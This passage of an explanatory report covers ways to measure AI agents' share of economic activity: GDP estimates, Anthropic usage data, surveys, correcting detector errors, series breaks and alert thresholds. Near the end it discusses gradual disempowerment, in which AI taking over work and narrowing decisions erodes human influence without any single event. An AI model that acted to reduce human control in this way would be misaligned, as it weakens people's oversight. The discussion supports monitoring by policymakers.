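Korinek and McKelvey's measure covers the cost and margin of running AI, whatever people use it for. A teenager's chat about football and an agent's work on a company's accounts count equally if they use the same computing. Much of the $250 billion was never sold, although Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) describes it as AI that people buy and sell. Korinek and McKelvey estimated prices for training inside AI companies and for answers that chatbots give for free.

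Several of the other inputs are guesses. The paper holds the rental price of each type of chip constant and bases the labour cost of AI services loosely on consumer web companies. A separate estimate based on worldwide chip sales, in which spending rose 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025, provides some support for the growth rate.

The price of AI may be an early sign worth watching as closely as the total. Korinek and McKelvey expect that if AI becomes a close substitute for human workers, buyers will compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's models. The price might then fall more slowly, and AI's share of GDP could climb quickly after years of looking small.

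### Delegated and collaborative use

Unlike statistical agencies, AI companies can see what people ask their models to do. For its Economic Index, Anthropic sorts a sample of conversations with Claude into two groups, automation and augmentation. In automation, a person delegates a task, such as translating a document, and gives little further input. In augmentation, the person collaborates with Claude by developing the work with it, learning from it or asking it to check something.

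Anthropic (2026) reports that people delegated tasks to Claude in 45% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, in November 2025 and collaborated with it in 52%. The collaborative share had risen five points since the previous edition of the report, and PPC Land puts it at 53% in February 2026. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its API delegate much more. Anthropic classed 77% of their use as automated in September 2025.

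The business share has since fallen sharply, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). This is odd because coding had been moving from the chat service to the API, where people tend to delegate more. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. The coding agent Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each as a separate task. The number of requests can therefore change when an agent works differently, even if it does the same amount for its user.

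The latest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than sessions on the chat service and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code when doing the same kind of work. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth on chat and Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. Delegation can therefore rise quickly when users switch products, even if the model and the task stay the same.

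These percentages are shares of Claude use, not of all work, so the delegated share could reach 90% while Claude did 1% of a country's office work. They also aren't based on the approval test. Someone who asks Claude for a translation has delegated it in Anthropic's sense, but may read every line before sending it to a customer.

Weighting each conversation by the amount of text the model processes would stop a one-line question from counting as much as a day's programming, but it would introduce other errors. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as much text. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks use a twentieth as much text.

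Anthropic's customers also differ from the workforce. Computing and mathematical jobs accounted for about 30% of respondents in the survey it published in June and roughly the same share of Claude use, but 4% of American employees. Changes in who signs up can move the figures too. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday and partly because more casual users had joined.

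Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making its technology look revolutionary, as Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out. Comparable figures from several AI companies would help with both problems.

### What business surveys ask

Official surveys cover the whole economy, but they mostly ask whether a firm uses AI. Estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's report for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, finds estimates from 9% to 78% for the share of American businesses that used AI in 2025. The lowest comes from the Census Bureau's old question about using AI to produce goods and services, and the highest from a survey of executives whose list of AI technologies included robots and self-driving vehicles.

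A yes-or-no question about whether firms use a technology also stops being useful once nearly all of them say yes. *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (AEA Committee on Economic Statistics, 2025) gives the example of the internet in its summary of a January 2025 American Economic Association working session. By the end of 2000, 89% of American businesses with at least 100 employees used the internet in some way, but only 13% used it for more advanced purposes such as selling online. Soon a firm that has rebuilt its claims department around AI may give the same answer about AI use as a firm whose staff read AI summaries in a search engine.

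The Census Bureau has occasionally asked firms for more detail about their use of AI. It ran one such supplement in late 2025 and early 2026, when about 18% of all firms used AI. Of the firms that used it, 10% said AI had replaced tasks, and 71% of those said it had replaced only a small number. These figures suggest that AI had replaced more than a small number of tasks at around 0.5% of all firms (18% × 10% × 29%). This is a share of firms rather than of work, and one large employer among them could account for more work than thousands of small ones.

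Surveys of workers can come closer to measuring how much work AI does. Goldschlag cites a study from late 2024 in which 27% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, and AI saved time equal to 1.4% of all working hours. But the time AI saves can differ from the amount of work it does. If an agent does a ten-hour job and its user spends nine hours correcting it, AI has saved only one hour. The estimate also predates most of the agents now in use.

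### What agents could do

The Remote Labor Index measures what AI agents can do, not how much firms use them. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which judges consider its work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

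A score of 41.3% means that agents succeeded on 41.3% of the projects tested, not that AI does 41.3% of remote work. If clients gave agents a tenth of such projects and the agents succeeded at the same rate, they would complete about 4% of the total. The index is a rough upper guide to what firms could hand over today, and it covers only freelance work that people can do at a computer. Firms might be able to hand over more than the score suggests, because an agent that completes nine-tenths of every project to a high standard could score zero, even if a person could easily finish the rest.

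The gap between what AI can do and how much firms use it may be a more useful early warning than the ability score itself. A high score with little use would mean that firms could automate a great deal quickly if costs, rules or habits changed.

### Labour's share of income

If machines do more of the work, workers might receive a smaller part of the income it generates. Labour's share of income, meaning wages and benefits divided by total income, therefore looks like a natural measure of automation. It also has a long series of official data, which the newer measures lack.

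Labour's share of value added can mislead, as the booking-software company shows. The share should fall when agents take over half of the tasks, but if everyone stays, it rises from 80% to 81.6%, because the AI bill is a payment to suppliers and so reduces value added. If the company instead buys no AI, raises its prices by 10% and keeps all its customers, value added rises to $280,000 and labour's share falls to 71%.

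Across a whole economy, labour's share of income also depends on the business cycle, workers' bargaining power, rents, how self-employed people's income is counted, and the mix of industries. Oil producers, for example, pay out far less of their income in wages than hospitals do. AI can change who earns the profits as well as who does the work. If a boom in chip sales raised profits faster than wages, labour's share would fall even before the chips had replaced any workers.

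Goldschlag cites research, based on a 2019 survey, which found that firms using AI tended to have lower labour shares, but also higher productivity and wages. AI use was most common among large and young firms, which may have differed from the rest before they adopted it. A fall in labour's share could support other evidence of automation, but it can't show on its own that machines are doing more of the work.

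### Better official figures

Statisticians could close part of the gap by recording what firms spend on AI services, as Coyle has argued they should. The Census Bureau plans to ask about AI expenses in the 2025 round of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, according to Goldschlag. By mid-2026 the bureau had published the survey's results only for 2023, so the 2025 answers are unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027.

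Spending figures also miss AI systems that firms build for themselves. Participants in the American Economic Association's session suggested asking firms separately whether they build their own AI, hire specialists to build it, or buy products that contain it. They also wanted changes to the codes that statisticians use to classify industries and occupations. Only one American industry code mentions AI, and it covers research laboratories. The next industry codes should apply from 2027 to 2031 and the next occupation codes from 2028 to 2037, so any omission could last for years.

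Goldschlag's 11 proposals, published in June 2026, mostly build on data that agencies already have. Two would help most with measuring work inside firms. Under the first, AI companies would publish usage data by a common method. Under the second, they would share information about their business customers with statistical agencies, which could match it to confidential records on employment and pay to see how each AI company's customers differ from other firms. Goldschlag also proposes asking about AI every year in the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey and asking employers how many people they hired or laid off because of it.

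None of these proposals would directly measure the share of work that AI completes without an employee's approval. For some kinds of work, firms could supply that number from their own logs. An insurer records each claim it settles and usually who settled it, so a statistical agency could ask how many claims the insurer settled in a month and how many of those no employee had approved. The same question would work for invoices and customer complaints. It would be much harder to answer for research, design or management, where people rarely divide the work into countable units.

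## Correcting the counts and combining them

A raw count of machine activity usually needs several corrections before it can be used as an estimate. Detectors mislabel some activity, the companies that publish figures change their definitions and gain customers, and each source covers only part of the economy. If an audit has measured a detector's errors, an analyst can correct for them; if not, the analyst can report a range. The analyst can also remove breaks from the series and then weight each sector by its size.

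### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector's sensitivity is the fraction of machine activity it catches. Its specificity is the fraction of human activity it correctly leaves out. The share it reports mixes the machine purchases it catches with the human purchases it mislabels:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

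true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector labels 3% of an online shop's purchases as made by AI agents, and it catches 80% of the purchases that agents make. The estimate of agents' true share of purchases then depends almost entirely on how often the detector mislabels purchases made by people.

| Specificity | Human purchases mislabelled | True share |
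|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3% | 0% |
| 98% | 2% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.5% |

In the middle row, agents made 1,282 of every 100,000 purchases, and the detector caught 1,026 of them. People made the other 98,718, and the detector mislabelled 2% of those, or 1,974. It therefore labelled 3,000 purchases as agent-made, about two-thirds of them wrongly. Sensitivity matters much less here. The true share would be 1.5% at 70% sensitivity and 1.1% at 90%.

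Counts of common activities are far easier to correct. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents, and its detector flagged 26.1% of them. An audit of 200 skills put the detector's sensitivity at 82.5% and its specificity at 94.2%, and correcting for these errors raised the share only slightly, to 26.5%. But if the detector had flagged 3%, the same formula would have given about −3.7%. A detector that wrongly flags 5.8% of safe skills should flag at least 5.8% of all skills even if none have flaws, so a 3% reading would mean that the audit's error rates didn't apply.

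Analysts often replace a negative corrected count with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. This zero means only that the detector can't distinguish the activity from false alarms.

The formula also can't recover a true share when a detector flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge that checked the conversations of transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known problem patterns, and in one batch it flagged none. The paper also warns against mixing units, because the judge's sensitivity was measured per pattern and the correction needed a figure per turn of conversation. Similarly, a sensitivity measured per website visit can't safely correct a count of purchases.

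### Auditing the detector

Estimating the two error rates requires running the detector on activity whose origin is already known. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, did this by giving every visitor a separate hidden copy of a test website. Seven AI agents each made 1,000 visits to book a flight, shop or post in a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks in 546 sessions. A classifier trained on 80% of the data, using both browser details and behaviour such as typing and scrolling, made no mistakes on the remaining 20%. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents.

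The classifier made no mistakes on the test set, but the set contained only about 109 human sessions. By a standard rule of thumb, a classifier that makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials could still have an error rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 2.8%. If this classifier labelled 3% of a shop's visits as made by agents, the true share could be between about 0.3% and 3%. The students also repeated each task, so the sessions weren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

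*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same problem. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the audit included only 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If none of the 32 had tested positive, the corrected figure would have been about 5.6%, and if two had, it would have been negative.

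Most of the auditing effort should therefore go into confirming human purchases. In the shop example with 98% specificity, auditing 1,000 human purchases leaves a standard error of nearly 0.6 percentage points on an estimate of 1.3%. Reducing that error to 0.2 points requires auditing about 8,000 human purchases. Auditing 100 agent purchases is enough to keep the added error below 0.1 points.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's method for calculating a confidence interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a bootstrap instead. It resampled the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new error rates to reflect the size of the audit and recalculating the share. For purchases, an analyst would resample whole shops, since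 orders at the same shop tend to resemble each other.

The audited cases also have to resemble the ones in the main count. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) describes "spectrum bias", which can arise when researchers validate a test on hospital patients, who are sicker than most infected people. An audit that used only agents that sign their requests would similarly overestimate sensitivity, because those agents are the easiest to recognise.

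Even a good audit goes out of date as agents change. Most of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested were easy to spot because they pasted text into forms or typed with only milliseconds between keys, but a software update could slow their typing. Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people. Suppose agents' true share of purchases doubles from 1.3% to 2.6% while the detector's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. With specificity still at 98%, the observed share stays at 3%, and anyone who kept using the old error rates would report no growth.

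A detector's sensitivity can also change when the mix of agents changes. If it catches 95% of purchases by Meta's Muse and 50% of those by other agents, its overall sensitivity is 74% when Muse makes 53% of agents' purchases and 59% when Muse makes 20%. Cloudflare's figure of one agent in seven doesn't imply a sensitivity of one-seventh, because some agents are far more active than others. Audits need to be repeated every few months, with new agents added as people start using them.

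### Screening first when the activity is rare

Payment companies currently report shares well under 0.1% for AI agents, and at that level no realistic detector is specific enough to apply to all purchases. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) dealt with the same problem in police crash reports, about one in a thousand of which involved pregnancy. It used a screen to select a small group of reports in which such cases were common, corrected for errors within that group, and separately estimated how many cases the screen had missed.

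Suppose a shop has a million orders and screens them for signs such as a data-centre address or a form filled in within a second. The screen picks out 5,000 orders, and the detector, with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, labels 41% of them as made by agents. The formula gives a true share of 50%, or 2,500 orders. The shop then investigates a random 10,000 of the other 995,000 orders and finds none made by agents. By the same rule of thumb as before, agents could have made up to 0.03% of the unscreened orders, or about 300. Agents made roughly 2,500 to 2,800 of the million orders, or 0.25% to 0.28%, before allowing for sampling error inside the screened group. Running the detector on all million orders would have produced about 20,000 false alarms.

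### Ranges where nobody knows the truth

Many proxies have no audited sample. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that an unaudited detector's output is compatible with any true share from 0% to 100%. A detector that labels 3% of purchases as made by agents might be picking them at random, and random labels carry no information about how many agents there are. The result holds for any number of detectors, because all of them could be wrong about the same purchases. Assuming only that agents are at least as likely as people to be flagged doesn't narrow the range either.

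Analysts can still make progress if they can defend a minimum for each error rate:

lowest true share = (observed share + minimum specificity − 1) ÷ minimum specificity

highest true share = observed share ÷ minimum sensitivity

The lowest value assumes that the detector misses no agents and makes as many false alarms as the minimum allows. The highest assumes no false alarms and as many misses as possible. For an observed share of 3%, the range narrows as the assumptions get stronger:

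| What the analyst is willing to assume | True share |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | 0–100% |
| It catches at least half of agents' purchases | 0–6% |
| It catches at least 80% | 0–3.75% |
| It catches at least 80% and is right about at least 98% of human purchases | 1.0–3.75% |
| At least 90% and at least 99% | 2.0–3.3% |

Economists call this partial identification. The name dates from the early 2000s, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the idea to the logician George Boole in 1854. Ling and colleagues take a similar approach in giving a range for real demand on x402, although its lower end depends on a choice about which sellers to trust.

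Labels can bound the share of orders placed by agents without any detector. If 0.4% of orders carry an agent's signature and at least 95% of those signatures are genuine, agents place at least 0.38% of orders. If customers confirm 90% of orders with a fingerprint and at least 99.5% of those confirmations are genuine, agents place at most 10.5% of orders without the customer's approval.

Poor coverage creates a wider range than detector error does. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) gives an example from Illinois, where only about 0.5% of people had taken a test by 6 April 2020. With no assumption about untested people, the range for the infection rate was at least 99.5 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since people usually needed symptoms or a known contact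 to get a test. Together with assumptions about the test's accuracy, this narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

Suppose a payment company handles 5% of a country's online orders and finds that agents placed 2% of them. The national share could be anything from 0.1%, if agents placed none of the other orders, to 95.1%, if they placed all of them. If the company offers a popular wallet for agents, it seems reasonable to assume that agents are no more common elsewhere, which shrinks the range to 0.1–2%. That assumption would fail if a rival wallet were even more popular with agents. Checking a random sample of the other 95% of orders would narrow the range without that assumption.

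Publishing the range under each assumption helps because readers who reject the strongest assumption can still use the other ranges. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) does this for COVID-19.

### Breaks in a series

A sudden jump or drop in a series may come from how the data were produced rather than from a change in machine activity. The Scottish Government's *Guide to basic quality assurance in statistics* lists changes of method, changes in question wording and errors in collating the data among the usual causes. For counts of machine activity, the most likely causes of this kind are a new definition, a new set of customers and missing data.

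Measured AI use among American firms jumped from about 10% to 17% because the definition changed. Under the new wording, it stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The best remedy is to run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Italy did this for five quarters from the start of 2003 when it replaced its labour force survey, as Discenza describes. If no overlap was planned, a statistical model of the series can estimate the size of the step, which is one of the methods in *Measuring discontinuities* (2017). The estimate is less reliable, though, if real growth sped up in the same month.

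Once analysts know the size of the step, they can rescale the older figures. The Dutch central bank, DNB, multiplies older figures by a constant, which preserves their growth rates. For the Census series the factor would be about 1.7, so an old reading of 4% would become 6.8%. Rescaling assumes that the newly counted uses, such as marketing and administration, always grew at the same rate as the old ones. It can also give impossible results for large shares, since an old reading of 65% would become 110%. A company that keeps its raw records can avoid these problems by applying the new definition to past data, as Cloudflare did with its crawler categories.

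A data provider's measured agent share can rise when it gains new clients, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose a fraud-screening firm's client shops take a million orders a month, 1% of them from agents. The firm then signs up a travel site with 250,000 orders a month, 6% of them from agents. Its overall agent share doubles to 2%, although the share at each client is unchanged. Comparing only the clients present in both months correctly shows no change. An analyst can multiply these matched monthly changes together to make a longer series, but should also report the new clients separately, because agents may be spreading fastest at businesses that have just started to measure them.

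Missing data does the most damage when it looks like a real number. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics couldn't collect rents for October 2025 during a lapse in government funding. Its software filled the gap with the same homes' rents from April, so the rent index showed no change for the month. The bureau later tested four other ways of filling the gap: copying November's change, averaging September's and November's, projecting from past trends, and simulating each home's rent from its history. These methods put the 12-month rise in October at 3.27% to 3.56%, compared with the published 3.02%. The difference lasted until the bureau surveyed the same homes again in April 2026, when the index caught up by rising 0.49% in a month, three times as much as in March.

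A count of agents' payments could go wrong in the same way if a wallet company stopped reporting, or if payments moved to a facilitator missing from the analyst's list. The total would drop as though agents had stopped buying, then jump when the data returned. The Bureau of Labor Statistics prints a dash for October 2025 in its price tables, and analysts counting agents' payments should mark missing figures the same way. They should also show the number of sources reporting each month beside the total. An analyst who fills a gap should choose a method that suits the purpose. Averaging the months on either side is simple, but it delays an early indicator by a month.

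### Adding sectors together

After making these corrections, the analyst can combine sectors by multiplying each sector's machine share by its share of total spending and adding the results. The ranges in this invented economy come from bounds like those described above.

| Sector | Part of spending | Machine share | Contribution to the total | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops and consumer services | 60% | 0.5–2% | 0.30–1.20 points | 0.90 |
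| Purchases between businesses | 35% | 1–10% | 0.35–3.50 points | 3.15 |
| Data and computing | 5% | 10–30% | 0.50–1.50 points | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | | 1.15–6.20% | 5.05 |

Machines account for between 1.15% and 6.2% of spending. The middle of that range is no more likely than any other point in it, so there is no basis for quoting 3.7% as a best estimate.

The last column shows where better data would help most. Purchases between businesses account for 62% of the uncertainty. If a survey narrowed the estimate of their machine share to 3–5%, the total would range from 1.85% to 4.45%, about half the current width. Data and computing has the widest range of shares, but the sector is so small that knowing its share exactly would narrow the total's five-point range by only one percentage point.

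Leaving out a sector because it has no data makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If another 5% of spending took place in a sector that nobody had measured, its machine share could be anything from 0% to 100%. Including it would widen the range for the total to between 1.1% and 10.9%.

These weights suit a value share, but a count share would need each sector's share of transactions instead. Weights also change over time. If data and computing grew from 5% to 10% of spending and shops' share fell by the same amount, the total would rise to between 1.6% and 7.6% without machines becoming more common in any sector. Publishing a second version of the total with fixed weights would show how much of a rise comes from such shifts.

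### One index or several series

The sector total only combines shares of spending, so its weights follow from the definition. A composite index merges unlike measures, such as bot traffic, algorithmic trading and agents' purchases, into a single score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes a long-running dispute about such indices. Supporters value a summary figure that attracts the press and policymakers, while critics object that the weights are arbitrary. The handbook doesn't take a side, but it describes weights as "essentially value judgements", which applies to equal weights too.

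For machine activity, the critics have the better case. In an index that averaged bots' share of page requests with AI agents' share of online spending, a one-percentage-point fall in bots' share would cancel out a roughly twentyfold rise in agents' share, from 0.05% to 1.05%. The handbook calls this compensability, and it is a serious fault in an indicator meant to warn of change in any one area.

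There is also no good way to test the weights. According to the United Nations guidelines for statistical offices, builders of an index can check their choice of components and weights by comparing the index with a reference series, such as GDP growth, but no official series of the machine share exists. The guidelines also recommend that each component have a clear relationship to the concept being measured. Bot traffic doesn't, because it can rise when agents shop more or when shops turn them away and they keep trying.

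The alternative in the guidelines is a dashboard, which shows the series side by side and so avoids both the weights and the loss of detail. However, readers can pick the series that suits them. *On dashboards and indicators with TP2* (2026), from the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), argues for starting with a total derived from theory and using the dashboard to break it down. The sector-weighted share can be that total. The dashboard would show each sector's range below it and, separately, the series that don't measure spending, such as bot traffic and algorithmic trading.

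### Why similar proxies add little evidence

When several proxies rise together, it is natural to feel more confident in each of them. How much confidence they add depends on whether their errors are related. If *n* estimates are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent estimates. Five estimates with unrelated errors are worth five. With a correlation of 0.9, five are worth 1.09, and even a thousand would be worth only 1.11.

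Counts of machine activity often share errors. Visa, Allium and Artemis worked together on stablecoin filters, and the trackers of x402 payments use overlapping lists of facilitators. If a list omits a busy facilitator, every count based on it will be too low. A composite index that includes two such series would also give double weight to what is really one measurement. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* suggests checking whether any indicator correlates above 0.95 with the overall index, a sign that it dominates.

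However, a high correlation between two series doesn't prove duplication. Two accurate measures of the same thing will also move together. In an example from the OECD handbook, measures of firms' internet use and website ownership had a correlation of 0.88 but arguably captured different stages of adoption. The analyst has to look at how each source collects its data and ask what could make both wrong at once.

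Several detectors can still be useful if an audit has measured each one's errors. In an example from Chen and colleagues, three AI models labelled toxic comments. Using each model's error rates and recording which models flagged each comment gave a range about half as wide as counting votes did.

A source with different weaknesses is usually more useful than another detector. A wallet company's records don't depend on how an agent types, and a survey of customers can reach people who use any wallet, though they may misremember what they approved. If agents' share of purchases was 1% according to three similar detectors and 4% according to the survey, the analyst would have good reason to audit the detectors again.

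## Setting the levels that should alert policymakers

An alert threshold is a level or growth rate of an indicator, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated response. Economists usually choose one by checking which readings came before past crises. AI agents have no history of crises to check, so policymakers have to work backwards from the level that would worry them and the time they need to respond. If they would worry once AI agents made 20% of purchases in a market, and a response takes two years, they may have to start when the share is 1.5%.

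### Which harm the alert is for

Different harms show up in different data, so a single threshold can't cover them all. The Flash Crash showed that exchanges need to watch for market instability in unusual trading patterns, not in a high share of automated trading.

Policymakers should separately track the value of disputed payments for which nobody can identify a responsible person or company. If an AI agent orders 500 lamps instead of five, for example, the shop, the wallet company and the agent's owner may each argue that someone else should pay. The value of these disputed payments could fall even as agents' purchases grow, if wallet companies begin to check who owns each agent.

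Displaced workers barely appear in payment records. Hiring figures and firms' own logs of the tasks that software completes would show more.

The broadest worry is that people could lose influence over the economy without any single event to react to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen through small improvements in AI. People influence the economy directly, through what they buy and how they vote, and indirectly, because companies and governments need their work. If AI does the work and makes more of the decisions, both kinds of influence weaken. The paper suggests tracking AI's share of GDP and the amount that AI spends without supervision, which is close to the value of machine-initiated transactions by AI agents. It leaves the critical levels of these measures as an open research question.

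*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that even if wages disappeared, people would still own the capital and receive the income from it, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with most of the economic power. An indicator for this harm needs to break down agents' spending by owner, because the agents of a million households could spend as much in total as those of one billionaire. The post also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI reliably served their interests, in which case more unsupervised spending would not be a harm in itself.

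*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the disempowerment argument for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. People have often resisted new technologies or changed how they were used, and organised opposition could slow or reverse the spread of AI. This is a good reason not to extend a growth curve decades ahead. But opposition takes time to organise, and people are more likely to organise if they can see what is changing.

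Counting approvals would also miss some loss of human influence. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, suggest looking at decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. Suppose three managers must agree before a company changes supplier. If software takes over two of the three votes, the smallest decisive group still has three members, but only one is a person. Or all three managers might keep their votes while software picks the two suppliers on their list. The payment record would then show full human approval, although the software had ruled out every other supplier. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and regular checks on whether an organisation could take its decisions back.

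### Testing a threshold against past crises

Economists who study currency crises have a well-developed way of choosing thresholds, called the signals method. *Leading indicators of currency crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart) proposed it, and *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000) explains how it works.

The researchers first define a crisis. Edison combines the fall in a country's currency with its loss of foreign reserves, and counts a crisis when the result is more than 2.5 standard deviations above that country's average. They then choose a threshold for an indicator, such as export growth, and count each month in which the indicator crosses it as a signal. The signal is good if a crisis follows within 24 months and a false alarm if none does.

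Suppose a country has 25 years of data, or 300 months, and four crises. The 24 months before each crisis make 96 months in which a signal would be good. An invented indicator signals in the most extreme tenth of months:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A = 20 | B = 10 |
| No signal | C = 76 | D = 194 |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares how often the indicator signals in calm periods with how often it signals before crises:

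noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]

The ratio here is (10 ÷ 204) ÷ (20 ÷ 96), or 0.24. A ratio of 1 would mean that the indicator was no more likely to signal before a crisis than at any other time. The researchers try a range of thresholds and keep the one with the lowest ratio. They set the threshold as a percentile of each country's history, so its level varies between countries. In Edison's example, a 10% loss of reserves would be a signal in Thailand, but Mexico would have to lose about half.

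Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart (2000), in *Early Warning System*, tested the method on 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. The best indicator of currency crises was the real exchange rate (adjusted for prices), which had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.22 and signalled at least once before 58% of the crises. The gap between domestic and foreign interest rates signalled before 86%, but its ratio was 1.00, no better than chance. Its share was high because a single signal at any time in the 24 months before a crisis was enough to count.

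The method works less well for rare events. About 27% of the months in the currency data came shortly before a crisis, and the chance of a crisis after a signal from the real exchange rate was 62%. If only 2% of months came before a crisis, an indicator with the same ratio would raise that chance to 8.5%, and about 11 of every 12 signals would be false alarms.

Even with dozens of crises to learn from, the results were mixed. Edison's version showed weaknesses in Asian economies months before the 1997 crisis, but it often missed crises or predicted ones that never came. Edison concluded that it could help with diagnosis but could not replace ordinary monitoring of each country.

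Bank regulators have turned a similar indicator into policy. When lending grows too fast, they can require banks to hold extra capital of up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets. They use the credit gap as a guide, the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and that ratio's long-term trend. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, found that the credit gap performed best among the indicators they compared. At a threshold of 10 percentage points, it predicted 67% of crises, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.16.

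Regulators still don't have to follow the credit-to-GDP guide automatically. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) warns that the guide "does not always work well". For example, the credit-to-GDP gap can widen because GDP has fallen, even if nobody has borrowed more. Regulators therefore compare the gap with other evidence, such as asset prices and surveys of lending conditions.

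Nobody can calibrate a threshold for AI agents in this way, because there are no past crises to put in the table. A and C are both zero, so calculating the noise-to-signal ratio requires dividing zero by zero. An analyst could still count false alarms, but minimizing them would produce a threshold so high that it never triggers. A handful of crashes have been linked to trading algorithms, but analysts can learn little from them about what would happen if agents bought a fifth of a country's groceries.

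### Working back from the time a response takes

Without past crises to guide them, policymakers can start from three numbers: the machine share of economic activity that would worry them, how fast that share is growing, and how long they would take to respond. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the machine share divided by everyone else's share. At a machine share of 20%, the odds are 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25.

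odds at the alert = odds at the level of concern ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

If the odds double every six months, they double four times in two years, so the alert should be set at odds of 0.25 ÷ 16, or about 0.016, which is a share of 1.5%. If the odds double every year, they double twice in that time, and the alert can be set at a share of 5.9%.

Using odds keeps the share below 100%. A share of 20% that doubled every six months would pass 100% in 14 months, which is impossible. Steady growth in the odds produces an S-shaped curve, in which the share rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again once few people are left to adopt the technology. Many technologies have spread roughly like this, although AI agents may not.

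| The odds double every | Alert for a two-year response |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 1.5% |
| 1 year | 5.9% |
| 5 years | 15.9% |

Algorithms in Indian stock futures spread at about the pace in the bottom row. A regulator watching a change that slow could wait until the share was close to the level of concern. AI agents' orders on Forter's network rose 16-fold in 90 days in the autumn of 2026. At that pace, their share of purchases would rise from 0.05% to 20% in less than seven months, and no threshold would give a two-year warning. Growth that fast rarely lasts, so a rate measured over a year or more is a better basis for setting the threshold.

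No evidence shows that harm begins at 20% rather than at some other share. If the odds double every six months, a 10% level of concern would put the alert at 0.7%, and a 40% level would put it at 4%. Policymakers would have to justify their choice by the harm they had in mind, since a 20% share of cinema tickets would probably matter less than a 5% share of hospital drug orders.

Policymakers also need a realistic estimate of the response time. The CFTC proposed rules for automated trading in December 2015 and withdrew them in June 2020 without adopting them. If a regulator also took four and a half years to respond to AI agents, and the odds doubled every six months, the alert level would need to be about 0.05%. Agents' share of Stripe's payments over the Black Friday weekend of 2026 was already about that level, although the count included purchases that a person had approved.

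### When the estimates are uncertain

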